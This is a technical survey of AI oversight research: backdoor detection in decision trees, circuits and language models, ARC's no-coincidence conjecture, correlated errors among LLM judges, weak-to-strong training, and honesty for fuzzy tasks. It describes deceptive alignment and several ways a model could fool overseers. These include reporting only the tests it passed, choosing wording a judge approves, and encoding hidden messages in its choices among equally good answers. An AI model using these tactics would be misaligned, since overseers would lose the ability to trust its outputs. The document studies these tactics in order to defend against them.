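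Decision trees are an example of how reading a function's structure can let a defender detect a trigger with little computation. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random, less than 0.05% of inputs reach a leaf deeper than 20 steps. Suppose the trigger reaches depth *a* in the clean tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, which give different answers, so the trees differ on at least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of inputs. If they may differ on at most a fraction ε = 2^−50, *a* + *b* must be at least 50. Since *a* is almost always 20 or less, *b* is almost always 30 or more. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and raise an alarm if the path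 is longer than 20 steps.

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-size decision trees, uniform inputs | Unknown from random examples, but yes if the learner can choose its own queries | Yes, with one evaluation |
| Functions defined by a random lookup table | No | Yes |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if computing discrete cube roots is hard | Open |
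| All polynomial-size circuits | No, under the assumptions in the next column | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The lookup tables prove that a class can be defendable without being learnable. But they are artificial, because any two random tables disagree on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no valid backdoor to plant. Nobody has found a natural class with this property. Decision trees don't qualify, because a defender with the tree's description can use it to answer queries and so learn the tree efficiently. Christiano and colleagues propose circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate, and UK AISI lists the problem as a central challenge. Such an example would show that reading a natural kind of program can expose a trigger even when nobody can learn the program from examples.

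The obvious extension of the decision-tree method to circuits fails on a known counterexample. The defender would check whether an input produces an unusual combination of values at some gate. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from a clean one on a single input, yet every combination of values occurs at every gate on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the check misses the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, but a defender would need to know which rewriting to try.

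### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) corrects for hidden behaviour without detecting it. The method resembles an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *N* but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then to add the two results. The three answers are all correct in at least 55% of attempts. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when computing it directly.

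A similar method works on a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input *x*\*, the defender picks two random points on a line through *x*\*, runs the model on both, and fits a straight line to the two outputs to estimate the output at *x*\*. Taken alone, each point has the same distribution as an ordinary input, so the attacker cannot corrupt many of these outputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates. The method needs neither labelled data nor access to the weights.

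These methods need two conditions, only one of which is a security assumption. First, the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest random sample. Second, the true function the model is supposed to compute must belong to a suitable family. The 2024 paper covers functions close to linear functions, polynomials, or "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees. It assumes the attacker controls the model but not the true function. Unlike in the defendability game, the attacker may choose the input to corrupt.

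The linear and polynomial methods also assume a known distribution of inputs, and they magnify the model's ordinary errors. In the basic linear method with 100 input variables, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs to keep the final error to at most 0.1. The attacker can still change the answer within that final error margin. If the true labels have only harmless random noise, an improved method removes systematic bias and magnifies errors somewhat less. For polynomials of degree *d* in *n* variables, the error grows by a factor of order (*nd*²)^*d*, which is about 730 million for *n* = 100 and *d* = 3, ignoring constants.

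In the contract example, the true function is the lawyer's judgement. Nobody has shown that this is close to a low-degree polynomial, and the protocols for low-degree oracles face the same obstacle. The guarantee is also weaker than correctness, because it ensures only that the answer is essentially what a clean model would have given, which can still be wrong.

An earlier defence, in the 2022 paper, averages the model's answers over inputs close to the one it was given. It assumes that the true function changes smoothly and that the defender knows roughly how far the trigger moves an input. A supplier who knew the defender's estimate could design a trigger that moves inputs further.

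### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ask more generally whether, when a network has a property that is far too unlikely to be luck, its structure always contains a reason that a program could check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal version for mathematics as a whole, that apparently outrageous coincidences happen for a reason. Eric Neyman gave a precise version in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

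The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. Let *C* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier *V*, which receives *C* and an advice string π, such that:

- for every *C* with property *P*, some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept;
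- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π makes *V* accept.

*P* would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. When *n* = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and a random circuit should send about one in a million of them to an output that also ends in 20 zeros. The expected number of such cases is about a million, and the chance of none is roughly e^−1,000,000, or about 2^−1,500,000. Neyman describes a way to draw random circuits that can produce fewer than 2^240,000 different circuits when *n* = 20. If random circuits behave like random permutations, it is extremely unlikely that even one of these has the property by luck. Some circuits do have it because of their structure, such as the one that flips every bit.

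If a version of the conjecture held for neural networks, every network with a sufficiently unlikely property would have a short explanation of that property that a program could check quickly. The property might be that a model never produces a certain harmful output on any of an extremely large number of inputs. An overseer could ask a supplier for the explanation instead of relying on tests on a sample of inputs. People would not need to understand the explanation, because the program would check it.

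Even so, the conjecture is weaker than a proof of safety. If it is true, an explanation exists, but there may be no efficient way to find it. The verifier may also accept circuits without property *P*. For example, some circuits leave the first *n* bits unchanged and scramble the rest. By a rough estimate, about 37% of these have *P* by chance, so the verifier must accept them. Neyman expects that it will also accept others of this type that lack *P*. The 99% guarantee covers only circuits drawn at random, so it does not rule out a supplier designing a circuit that the verifier wrongly accepts.

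### Reasons to believe or doubt it

The main argument in favour is that surprising patterns in mathematics tend to have explanations. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in one sense more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, although their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Neyman also reports experiments in which small reversible circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it. Larger circuits may have the property for less obvious reasons, so these experiments are weak evidence for the general claim.

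The main argument against the conjecture is that it is close to a statement most complexity theorists reject. If 99% were changed to 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean that whenever a "yes" answer to a type of question has a short, checkable proof, a "no" answer has one too. Neyman's version is much weaker, because the verifier can make mistakes on circuits without the property, but it is unclear whether this is enough to make it true. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, predicts that the principle holds for compressible systems but not in general.

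ARC may also have to revise the exact statement. An early version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could handle those by testing a few random inputs, without needing an explanation. ARC says it would revise the current version if someone found a similar shortcut. Hilton adds that ARC would probably have to abandon it if random reversible circuits had the property much more often than expected.

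Obfuscation does not refute the conjecture. The advice string for an obfuscated circuit could contain the original circuit, an explanation of why the original has the property, and the random bits used to obfuscate it. The verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. But an overseer who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no feasible way to recover this information.

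The conjecture may never be proved. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that appears to work.

### Heuristic arguments and progress so far

ARC wants explanations in the form of heuristic arguments, which estimate how a system behaves from its structure and from stated assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent. For example, suppose someone wants to estimate what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. She checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 do, so a sampling estimate is 52%. A heuristic argument might instead assume that each number independently has a 50% chance of having an even number of prime factors. Under that assumption, the 1,000 checked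 numbers give no information about the rest, and the estimate is 50.000002%.

The heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if its assumptions are wrong. But it does not rely on unseen behaviour resembling seen behaviour, which is the assumption a backdoor exploits. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, someone can point out the structure responsible and correct the estimate.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) use an approximation for wide networks to show when a neural network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Its activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) must average zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU and GeLU must be shifted to meet it. Dunbar and Aaronson propose extending the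 conjecture from circuits to such networks, but they don't prove it there. They write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and people should expect to find them in AI models.

The online post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms under one extra assumption. The conjecture remains open.

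The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a related idea, the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes the principle as follows: for any network architecture, some method that reads the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling can, on average over random weights. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving such structure.

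### A small circuit on top of opaque functions

Interpretability research may eventually explain how a model combines the results of its internal processes without explaining the processes themselves. UK AISI proposes to represent this partial understanding as a small circuit that calls opaque heuristic functions. Researchers have used the same kind of representation to study privacy, fairness and prover-estimator debate.

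For the drafting model, the functions might include tests of whether an email concerns a sale and whether the client sounds hurried, and the circuit would use the results to select which clauses to write. If the circuit receives 30 yes-or-no results, there are about a billion possible combinations. An overseer could check all of these, but not every possible email.

A bound on the circuit's size might also avoid the hardness results, because most encryption techniques need large circuits. In the proof that polynomial-size circuits are not defendable, the attacker hides an encrypted secret in a circuit that grows with the input. A small enough circuit might not have room for that secret. A bound on the number of layers would not have the same effect, since the black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues can be added to a network with four or more layers without making it deeper.

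This workaround succeeds only if the opaque functions contain no hidden behaviour. A supplier could put the whole backdoor inside the function that judges whether a client sounds hurried, and the small circuit would look harmless to the overseer. She would therefore need to assume something about the functions, such as that each is accurate on inputs the supplier did not choose. UK AISI presents the idea as a set of open questions, including whether the hardness of detecting backdoors changes in this setting and whether an overseer could use the idea to find contexts in which a model would misbehave.

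### Trained language models

The hardness results apply only partly to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes earlier work that uses indistinguishability obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary networks, including language models, but notes that such obfuscation is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another construction for language models. It prevents any efficient attacker from finding an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but does not fully hide the backdoor's existence.

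Nobody has shown that a class containing modern language models is efficiently defendable. White-box methods can still help in practice. Dunbar and Aaronson cite work that used them to detect backdoors, and Hilton reports in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using a model's internals estimate the chance of rare outputs better than naive sampling does. But success on known examples doesn't bound what a method would miss in a model designed to defeat it.

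A language model could also acquire hidden behaviour without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. Evaluation awareness would help a model make this distinction. The analogy does not extend to the random trigger, because in deceptive alignment the training data and the model's architecture determine which inputs cause the bad behaviour. A defence that learns a fresh copy of the model is also less convincing here, since a similar learning process produced the problem.

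Deliberate cryptographic obfuscation is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, but Christiano and colleagues think a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They point out that the developer, unlike the defender in their game, can see the training data and the whole training process. In their hardness proof, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger. ARC similarly plans to watch for structure as training adds it to the weights. To do this, a law firm that buys a finished model would need the supplier's training records as well as the weights, and some reason to believe the records are genuine.

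## When errors and pieces of evidence are independent

Few of the checks described so far are conclusive alone, so an overseer will usually want several. For example, three lawyers can review one draft, or a model can give ten reasons for a claim. Extra checks add more when their errors are independent, meaning that if one check fails, another is no more likely to fail.

Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10% of drafts and the firm follows the majority. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With seven such reviewers, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

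Now suppose that half of each reviewer's errors come from a shared flaw, such as a mistake in a textbook they all studied. The flaw misleads all three on 5% of drafts. On the rest, each reviewer errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps the individual error rate at 10%. The majority now errs about 5.8% of the time. Seven reviewers lower this to 5.02%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 5%. The firm could not detect the problem from the reviewers' separate track records, because each is right 90% of the time in both cases.

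### Judges, models and evidence from one model

Independence matters both when several people or models judge the same draft by vote and when one model oversees another. In the second case, a judge that shares the drafting model's misconceptions will approve the drafts it most needs to reject. In both cases the overseer chooses the judges and can compare their errors on questions with known answers.

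Independence among pieces of evidence is hardest to establish when one model supplies them all, because the model benefits from a favourable verdict and chooses what the overseer sees. For example, an unsound contract might have a 10% chance of passing each of 100 possible tests, independently of the others. If the overseer picks ten tests at random, the contract has a one in ten billion chance of passing them all. But it will pass about ten of the 100 by luck, and the model could report only those. The reported passes would then be little evidence that the contract is sound, even though the test results are independent.

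Pieces of evidence can also share an origin. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) considers a model that writes a skill (reusable instructions for an AI agent), infers what the skill should do, generates examples and then judges them. One misunderstanding of the goal could produce favourable results at every stage. The paper proposes recording known common sources in a graph, but notes that two judgements with no link in the graph may still be dependent.

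A judge may also be wrong about how independent its sources are. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the claimed source of a message changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing authenticates the claim. A model could therefore write a second opinion itself and attribute it to another source. The same paper found that models adopt another system's errors more often when they already find the wrong answer plausible, so a prover that knows which wrong answers its judge finds plausible could choose those.

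### How much independence an argument needs

UK AISI lists independence of evidence as an open problem in its complexity agenda. The institute is concerned that an AI system could make people overconfident by giving them many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. It asks how to recognise independence in practice, for which topics to expect it, and what form of independence a soundness proof needs. It also asks whether oversight methods could themselves settle questions about independence, for example by having two models debate whether two studies used the same data.

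Another of its questions is whether a weaker notion of independence would be enough to ensure stability in prover-estimator debate. Since the July 2026 correction to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an argument can be ρ-stable without any independence, but independence would make the argument's conclusion more certain.

In the caffeine example, misjudging two of the eight favourable studies removes the majority. Suppose a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each study. Her chance of losing the majority could be as high as 4% if we assume nothing about how her errors are related, but it is about 0.27% if they are independent.

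Pairwise independence, which concerns only two studies at a time, is nearly as good. The eight studies form 28 pairs, and she misjudges both studies in a given pair 0.01% of the time, so the chance that she misjudges two or more studies is at most 0.28%. An even weaker assumption, that she misjudges both studies in any given pair with probability at most β, gives a bound of 28β. These bounds help someone who combines the studies herself, but they do not strengthen the debate theorem, because it has to withstand errors in the estimator's probabilities and a dishonest estimator can make those errors coincide.

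For some questions, the dependence is hard to estimate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight protocols cannot satisfactorily assess whether a future AI agent will be safe. Each subtask in the assessment produces a probability, such as the chance that the agent answers a certain type of question honestly, and these probabilities depend on each other in complicated ways. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can represent such dependence, but the theorem covers only a small, fixed number of subclaims per split.

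### Shared errors in language models

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

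The expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show, so κ = 0 means no excess agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike.

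*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. These baselines are probably too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even models with nothing in common would tend to choose them.

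Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost a panel. The panel had nine judges from seven model families. Most of the tasks used pairs of sentences, for example asking whether one follows from the other, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth:

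effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/*r*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

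The first four rows of the table give Kohli's results. The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Task | Judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
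| Same task, different texts (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | Not given |

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the value of panels, because nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the right answers. Panels can also help when their judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed every individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

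Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for different models. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of answers removes at most 10% of the error variance.

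It is less clear that people's errors are more independent than models'. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, but the right answer was whatever most people chose, so the majority could never be wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the models' correlation may come from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

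### Shared misconceptions or hard questions?

Judges can also fail together because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated excess correlation between models shrinks greatly and sometimes becomes negative when the statistical model allows questions to differ in difficulty. Kohli also allowed for difficulty but found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

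Kohli defined difficulty by disagreement among people, whereas the other paper inferred it from the models' answers. Under the second method, a question looks hard if every model shares a misconception about it.

An overseer who counts votes gets the wrong answer whether most judges err because the question is hard or because similar training data gave them the same misconception. But the fix depends on the cause. More capable judges might help with hard questions, while a shared misconception requires judges with different training.

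### When a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes

A similar condition applies to weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels the data that trains a stronger one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2023 that the stronger model can become more accurate than the weaker one. For this to happen, the stronger model must fail to learn some of the weaker model's mistakes.

If a weak model mislabels 10% of contracts at random, the student finds no pattern in the mistakes, and the rule that best fits the labels is still the correct one. But if the weak model labels every contract in a foreign currency as unsound, a capable student can learn to do the same.

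Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur gave a mathematical version in 2024 for models that predict numbers. They assumed that training finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels among all those the student can express. They also assumed that this set of functions contains the true function and is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

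where the errors are mean squared errors and the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08. If the student can reproduce the labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the bound promises no improvement. This makes the condition harder to meet as students become stronger, because a student that can express more functions can also copy more mistakes.

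Goel and colleagues looked for the effect in language models, using 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from the supervisor's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy, learned from supervisors with 79.2% accuracy, and finished at 82.5%.

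To see how often students followed their supervisors' mistakes, the researchers also trained copies of the students on the right answers. On questions that such a copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained by the supervisor was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided most, but not all, of the mistakes it was capable of avoiding.

The largest student had about nine billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for current frontier models. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which could reduce the gains, although Goel and colleagues measured this trend among models of similar accuracy, not between weak supervisors and strong students. *Learning Theory*, another UK AISI research agenda, includes the questions of how large the remaining errors are and whether an adversary could exploit them.

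### Weaker assumptions and how to test them

An overseer could replace independence with a limit on the correlation between judges' errors. For a very large panel whose members each err 10% of the time, a standard inequality limits the majority's error rate to

0.09*r* / (0.09*r* + 0.16),

where *r* is again the average correlation, as long as *r* is at most about 0.44. If *r* is zero, the bound is zero, so a large panel needs only uncorrelated errors, not full independence. With *r* = 0.05 the bound is 2.7%, but with *r* = 0.2 it is about 10%, no better than one reviewer. At Kohli's 0.39 it is 18%. These are worst cases. In the textbook example the correlation is about 0.47, yet a large panel errs only 5% of the time.

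The overseer needs questions with known answers to estimate the correlation. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions, but they apply only to the judges and the kind of question tested.

She could instead assume a limit on shared failures, for example that most of the panel is wrong together on at most 1% of drafts. This is close to assuming the conclusion, but she can test it. By the rule of three, 300 random drafts with no shared failure would support the 1% limit with 95% confidence. The correct verdicts for this test must come from outside the panel. For this reason, Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench in which models from the same families as the judges had supplied some of the labels. Like other average-case limits, the limit on shared failures may not hold for a model that learns which drafts fool the panel.

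The third substitute is diversity by construction: choosing judges with different developers, data or training methods and assuming their errors will differ. This requires no labelled questions, but the assumption has often failed when researchers checked it. *SynthAVE* did find a lower correlation between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, more than the loss of two average judges would explain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove shared errors. An overseer who adds a different kind of judge should therefore measure whether the correlation falls.

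When one model supplies all the evidence, the overseer can select the evidence herself. If she draws ten of the 100 contract tests at random after the model has submitted its draft, the model can no longer report only the tests it happened to pass. She would still have to check that the tests do not all share a flaw.

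## Tasks without a single right answer

The theorems about debate and interactive proofs concern decision problems. Their soundness and completeness guarantees are defined only once someone has specified which answers are right.

Much of what people ask of a language model has no fixed right answer. Suppose a client asks the law firm's model for a strategy to renegotiate a supply contract. Several strategies might work equally well, and experienced lawyers might disagree about them. A lawyer's opinion of a strategy may also depend on how the model words it. The protocols for checking a single model need a full description of the computation, and nobody could write one for this task.

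*Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls tasks "crisp" if they have clear evaluation criteria and "fuzzy" if they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't define one. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without evidence.

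The aether question had an answer that physicists did not yet know, but some questions have no answer until the people concerned decide what they want. Whether a supplier will survive the next ten years is a matter of fact, even if nobody can predict it, but how much risk the client should take depends on what the client wants. Most attempts to weaken the theorems' assumptions help only when an answer exists but is unknown.

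### Turning an output into yes-or-no questions

The usual solution is to let the model produce its output and then ask yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether every passage of a draft contract is acceptable. Li and colleagues do this for an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The debate is about particular claims in the finished paper, such as whether a statistical assumption is justified. They suppose that an assumption is justified if most of the correct published papers support it.

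Once the draft and the list of questions are fixed, the theorems apply in full to the claim that the answer to every question on the list is yes. The contract shows how much the list can leave out.

The draft might have no clause limiting the client's liability, even if all 200 passages are acceptable. A lawyer could add a question about liability, but only if she thought of it. Li and colleagues give a similar example of an unstated requirement: a researcher should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then choose the most surprising one to analyse. A paper that broke this requirement could still contain only true sentences.

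Finding contradictions between passages also requires separate questions. A draft with 200 passages has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. A debater could point the lawyer to two passages that contradict each other, but only if the claim under debate covers pairs of passages.

A subtler problem arises if every clause is within the acceptable range but towards the end that favours the supplier. The client would pay a little early, wait a little longer for deliveries and have a little less time to complain. The lawyer would answer yes to all 200 questions and still advise against signing. She could add the question "is the contract balanced overall?", but the list was supposed to replace broad judgements of that kind.

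Finally, the lawyer's answers depend on wording. In the theory, she is an oracle that takes a string of text, so "is this notice period acceptable?" and "would you advise a friend to accept this notice period?" are different inputs. They may get different answers, and both would be correct by definition. The model writes the passages, so it can search for wording that she approves. The theorem then guarantees that she would approve each passage as written, even if a plainer version of the same clause would have worried her.

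### Agreeing on the steps during the debate

A debate can start without a full description of the computation. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the prover splits a claim into subclaims as it goes and states which are true. At the start, everyone needs to agree only on a simple rule for combining the answers at each step, such as a majority vote.

The challenger then either disputes a subclaim or shows that the split is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support its claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the prover has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random therefore finds a false subclaim about a quarter of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so the challenger objects to the split. Li and colleagues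 consider this restriction on splits natural for fuzzy human judgements, and Chen and colleagues take the same view of robustness.

This removes the need for a complete plan, but the main claim still needs a right answer, because the rule must return that answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are correct. For example, the prover might propose the rule that a negotiation strategy is good if it worked in most similar cases. The lawyer would have to accept both that rule and the prover's choice of similar cases. The protocol also allows her to reject a valid split into subclaims because it is hard to verify, but then the debate cannot use that split.

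### Honesty instead of correctness

UK AISI notes that the current theorems guarantee nothing for problems with no perfect answer, so the debate could output anything. It hopes that a formal definition of honesty, a weaker property than correctness, would at least ensure that the debate returns the model's best guess. With this weaker goal, prover-estimator debate might also need less stability and computing power.

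Its tentative definition compares runs in which the model answers correctly with runs in which it doesn't. The model is honest if no small circuit that can call the prover's available strategies (the set 𝒜) can distinguish the two kinds of run more than about ε better than chance. Suppose the model has learned that French law voids a certain type of clause, but sometimes labels such a clause valid. A small circuit could ask a copy of the model the same legal question, compare the answers, and flag the runs with wrong answers. The definition therefore forbids errors that the model could have recognised.

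Suppose the client asks whether a supplier will still be in business in ten years, and no available strategy does better than a coin toss. The model will be wrong about half the time, but it counts as honest because no circuit can identify which runs are wrong. UK AISI wants this result because the model could not meet a requirement to be correct.

The definition also admits some dishonest models. Suppose the evidence gives each of 1,000 suppliers a 90% chance of surviving, with nothing to distinguish them, and the model outputs that all of them will fail. It is right about roughly 100 of them. No circuit can identify which 100, so the model passes, even though its output is the opposite of what the evidence supports. A model that was wrong in every run would also pass, because there would be no correct runs to compare.

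This assumes that "better than chance" means flagging correct runs more often than incorrect ones. If it meant being right more than half the time, a model that sensibly predicted survival for every supplier would fail the test, because a circuit that labelled every run "correct" would be right 90% of the time. One fix would be to require that no small circuit with the same strategies answers correctly much more often than the model does. The model that predicts failure would then count as dishonest, because a circuit could reverse its answers.

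Repairs of this kind don't help when a question has no correct answer. If the client asks how much risk to take, no run is correct or incorrect, so we cannot make the comparison that the definition requires.

### Probabilities instead of answers

A model could also report probabilities. In a Bayesian approach, the overseer starts with prior probabilities and updates them on the evidence, and the correct output is the resulting posterior probability. Calculating it exactly usually takes too much computation. Thirty uncertain yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations, and UK AISI points out that even basic Bayesian inference over graphs of polynomial size takes exponential time in general.

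It therefore expects formal results to need a weaker notion of success, for example outcome indistinguishability, which the estimator needs in prover-estimator debate. Here it would mean that no test in a chosen class can distinguish outcomes drawn from the model's probabilities from outcomes drawn from the true posterior. In the supplier example, a model that gave each company a 10% chance of surviving would fail a test that counted survivors, since its probabilities imply about 100 survivors and the posterior implies about 900.

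How much this guarantees depends on the tests. If half the suppliers had a 99% chance of surviving and the other half 81%, a model that assigned 90% to all of them would pass the counting test. Detecting the error would require another test that compares the two groups. The posterior also depends on the prior, so two lawyers with different starting assumptions can disagree about the right probability after seeing the same evidence. UK AISI lists the whole approach as an open problem.

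### Free choices among good answers

When many answers are equally good, a model can choose among them for its own reasons. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. For example, a model that gives research advice might make only sound suggestions while systematically leaving out what the researchers have overlooked. Each suggestion would earn a high reward, even though the omissions together would do harm.

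If 1,000 drafts of a contract would all get the top score, a model's choice among them can carry about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). Over 100 contracts, that adds up to about 1,000 bits, enough to encode a message of about 125 characters. The model could also use its choices to pursue a goal, for example by always picking the dispute procedure that suits one supplier.

Pfau and Irving state the problem in two forms. In the first, the model maximises a secret second reward while still doing nearly as well as possible on the official one. In the second, it uses its choices to transmit extra bits unrelated to the task. They care mostly about the secret reward, but the second form is easier to define because it doesn't involve that reward. They reason that choices that can't carry much information will be hard to use for another goal.

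The goal is for the model to make no use of its freedom to choose among the best answers. Picking uniformly at random would achieve this, but finding all the best answers and sampling from them is usually intractable. Training methods can reward randomness directly, but a model could then earn this reward by varying the names of variables in a program while leaving the choices that matter unchanged.

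A standard trick from theoretical computer science also fails. The overseer picks a random hash function, which maps each text to a short string of bits, and accepts only answers whose hash is all zeros. A 10-bit hash would leave about one of the 1,000 drafts. But if a draft has ten places where either of two words would do, the model can write 1,024 versions of it and can probably find one that passes without changing anything important. A longer hash would leave fewer versions, but the work of finding an acceptable answer doubles with each extra bit. Pfau and Irving expect that realistic tasks could have thousands of such choices.

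They propose a game instead.

1. A challenger secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
2. The model produces an output.
3. If the classifier does not label the output evil, the model wins.
4. If it does, the challenger wins only by producing an output that scores about as well and is not labelled evil.

If the model always wrote the same draft out of the 1,000, the challenger would label that draft evil and offer another. The model's best strategy is to choose uniformly at random, so that the challenger guesses its draft only once in 1,000 games. Pfau and Irving also assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. Under that assumption, at least half of the model's outputs are good when both sides play perfectly.

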